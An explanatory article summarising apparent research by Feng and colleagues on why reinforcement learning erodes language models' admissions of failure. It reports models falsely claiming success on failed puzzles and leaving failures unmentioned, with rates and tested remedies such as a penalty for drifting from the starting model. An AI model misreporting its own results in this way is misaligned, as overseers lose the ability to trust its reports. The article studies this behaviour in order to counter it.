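If three of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.375. Each word in a successful attempt then gets a credit of 0.625, and each word in a failed one gets −0.375. An honest admission appears in a failed attempt, so its words get the same −0.375 as the faulty arithmetic. Feng and colleagues examined 517 groups that mixed successes and failures, and the credit counted against admissions in all of them.

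False claims of success in failed attempts lose the same amount of credit. But similar wording gains credit when it appears in correct answers, so this kind of training may reinforce claims of success overall.

In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the words of the admission from this credit raised disclosure by 0.19 on average. There was no clear effect in three larger experiments with 15 or 20 pairs each. Removing the negative credit for failures altogether didn't make the runs more alike, and it lowered the solve rate by about six percentage points. If this credit were the main influence, disclosure should have fallen in nearly every run, but it ended higher than it started in half of them.

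### A partial remedy

Feng and colleagues had more success with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting version. InstructGPT's training included a penalty of this sort, but some newer methods for training reasoning models leave it out. The researchers applied it only to failed attempts in the correct format. For each word, the penalty was proportional to

eʳ − r − 1,

where r is the logarithm of the starting model's probability for that word divided by the current model's. The penalty is zero when the two agree. It rises to 0.31 if the current model is half as likely to use the word as the starting model was, and to 6.70 if it is a tenth as likely.

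With the 1.5B model on Countdown, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure across runs from 0.189 to 0.089. It also lowered the solve rate by about six percentage points. Disclosure varied less partly because the model learned more slowly, but it still varied less than in unpenalised runs that had reached a similar solve rate. The average rate of false claims didn't change.

The 7B model benefited more. Among its failures, the share it falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it left unmentioned fell from 21% to 2%. Its solve rate rose by about seven points. Feng and colleagues tested only one model of this size on one task, so they don't conclude that the penalty has no downside in larger models.

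The penalty worked by preserving the model's existing habits, so it would encourage an agent that began by hiding its failures to keep hiding them. Applying the penalty only around the admission had no clear effect, at least at the strength tested. The penalty had to cover the reasoning before the admission, which is also where the model learns to solve the puzzles. This may explain why the smaller model solved fewer puzzles as it became more consistent.

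It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial coding agents, because the models were small, the puzzles had exact answers, and in most of the experiments the researchers had taught the model a particular way of admitting failure. When training continued to step 600, three runs of the 1.5B model admitted almost none of their failures by the main measure, though they still admitted some by broader measures. Five runs of the 7B model ranged from 0 to 0.918. The variation at step 300 may therefore have arisen partly because candour disappeared faster in some runs than in others.

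The more obvious remedy, rewarding the admission directly, worked in some of Feng and colleagues' tests, but only while the model still sometimes admitted failure. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does, so there is nothing to reward once the admissions stop. In the programming experiments, reward alone couldn't bring back accurate failure reports after they had disappeared. A developer who plans to reward candour should therefore start before training on test results removes it.
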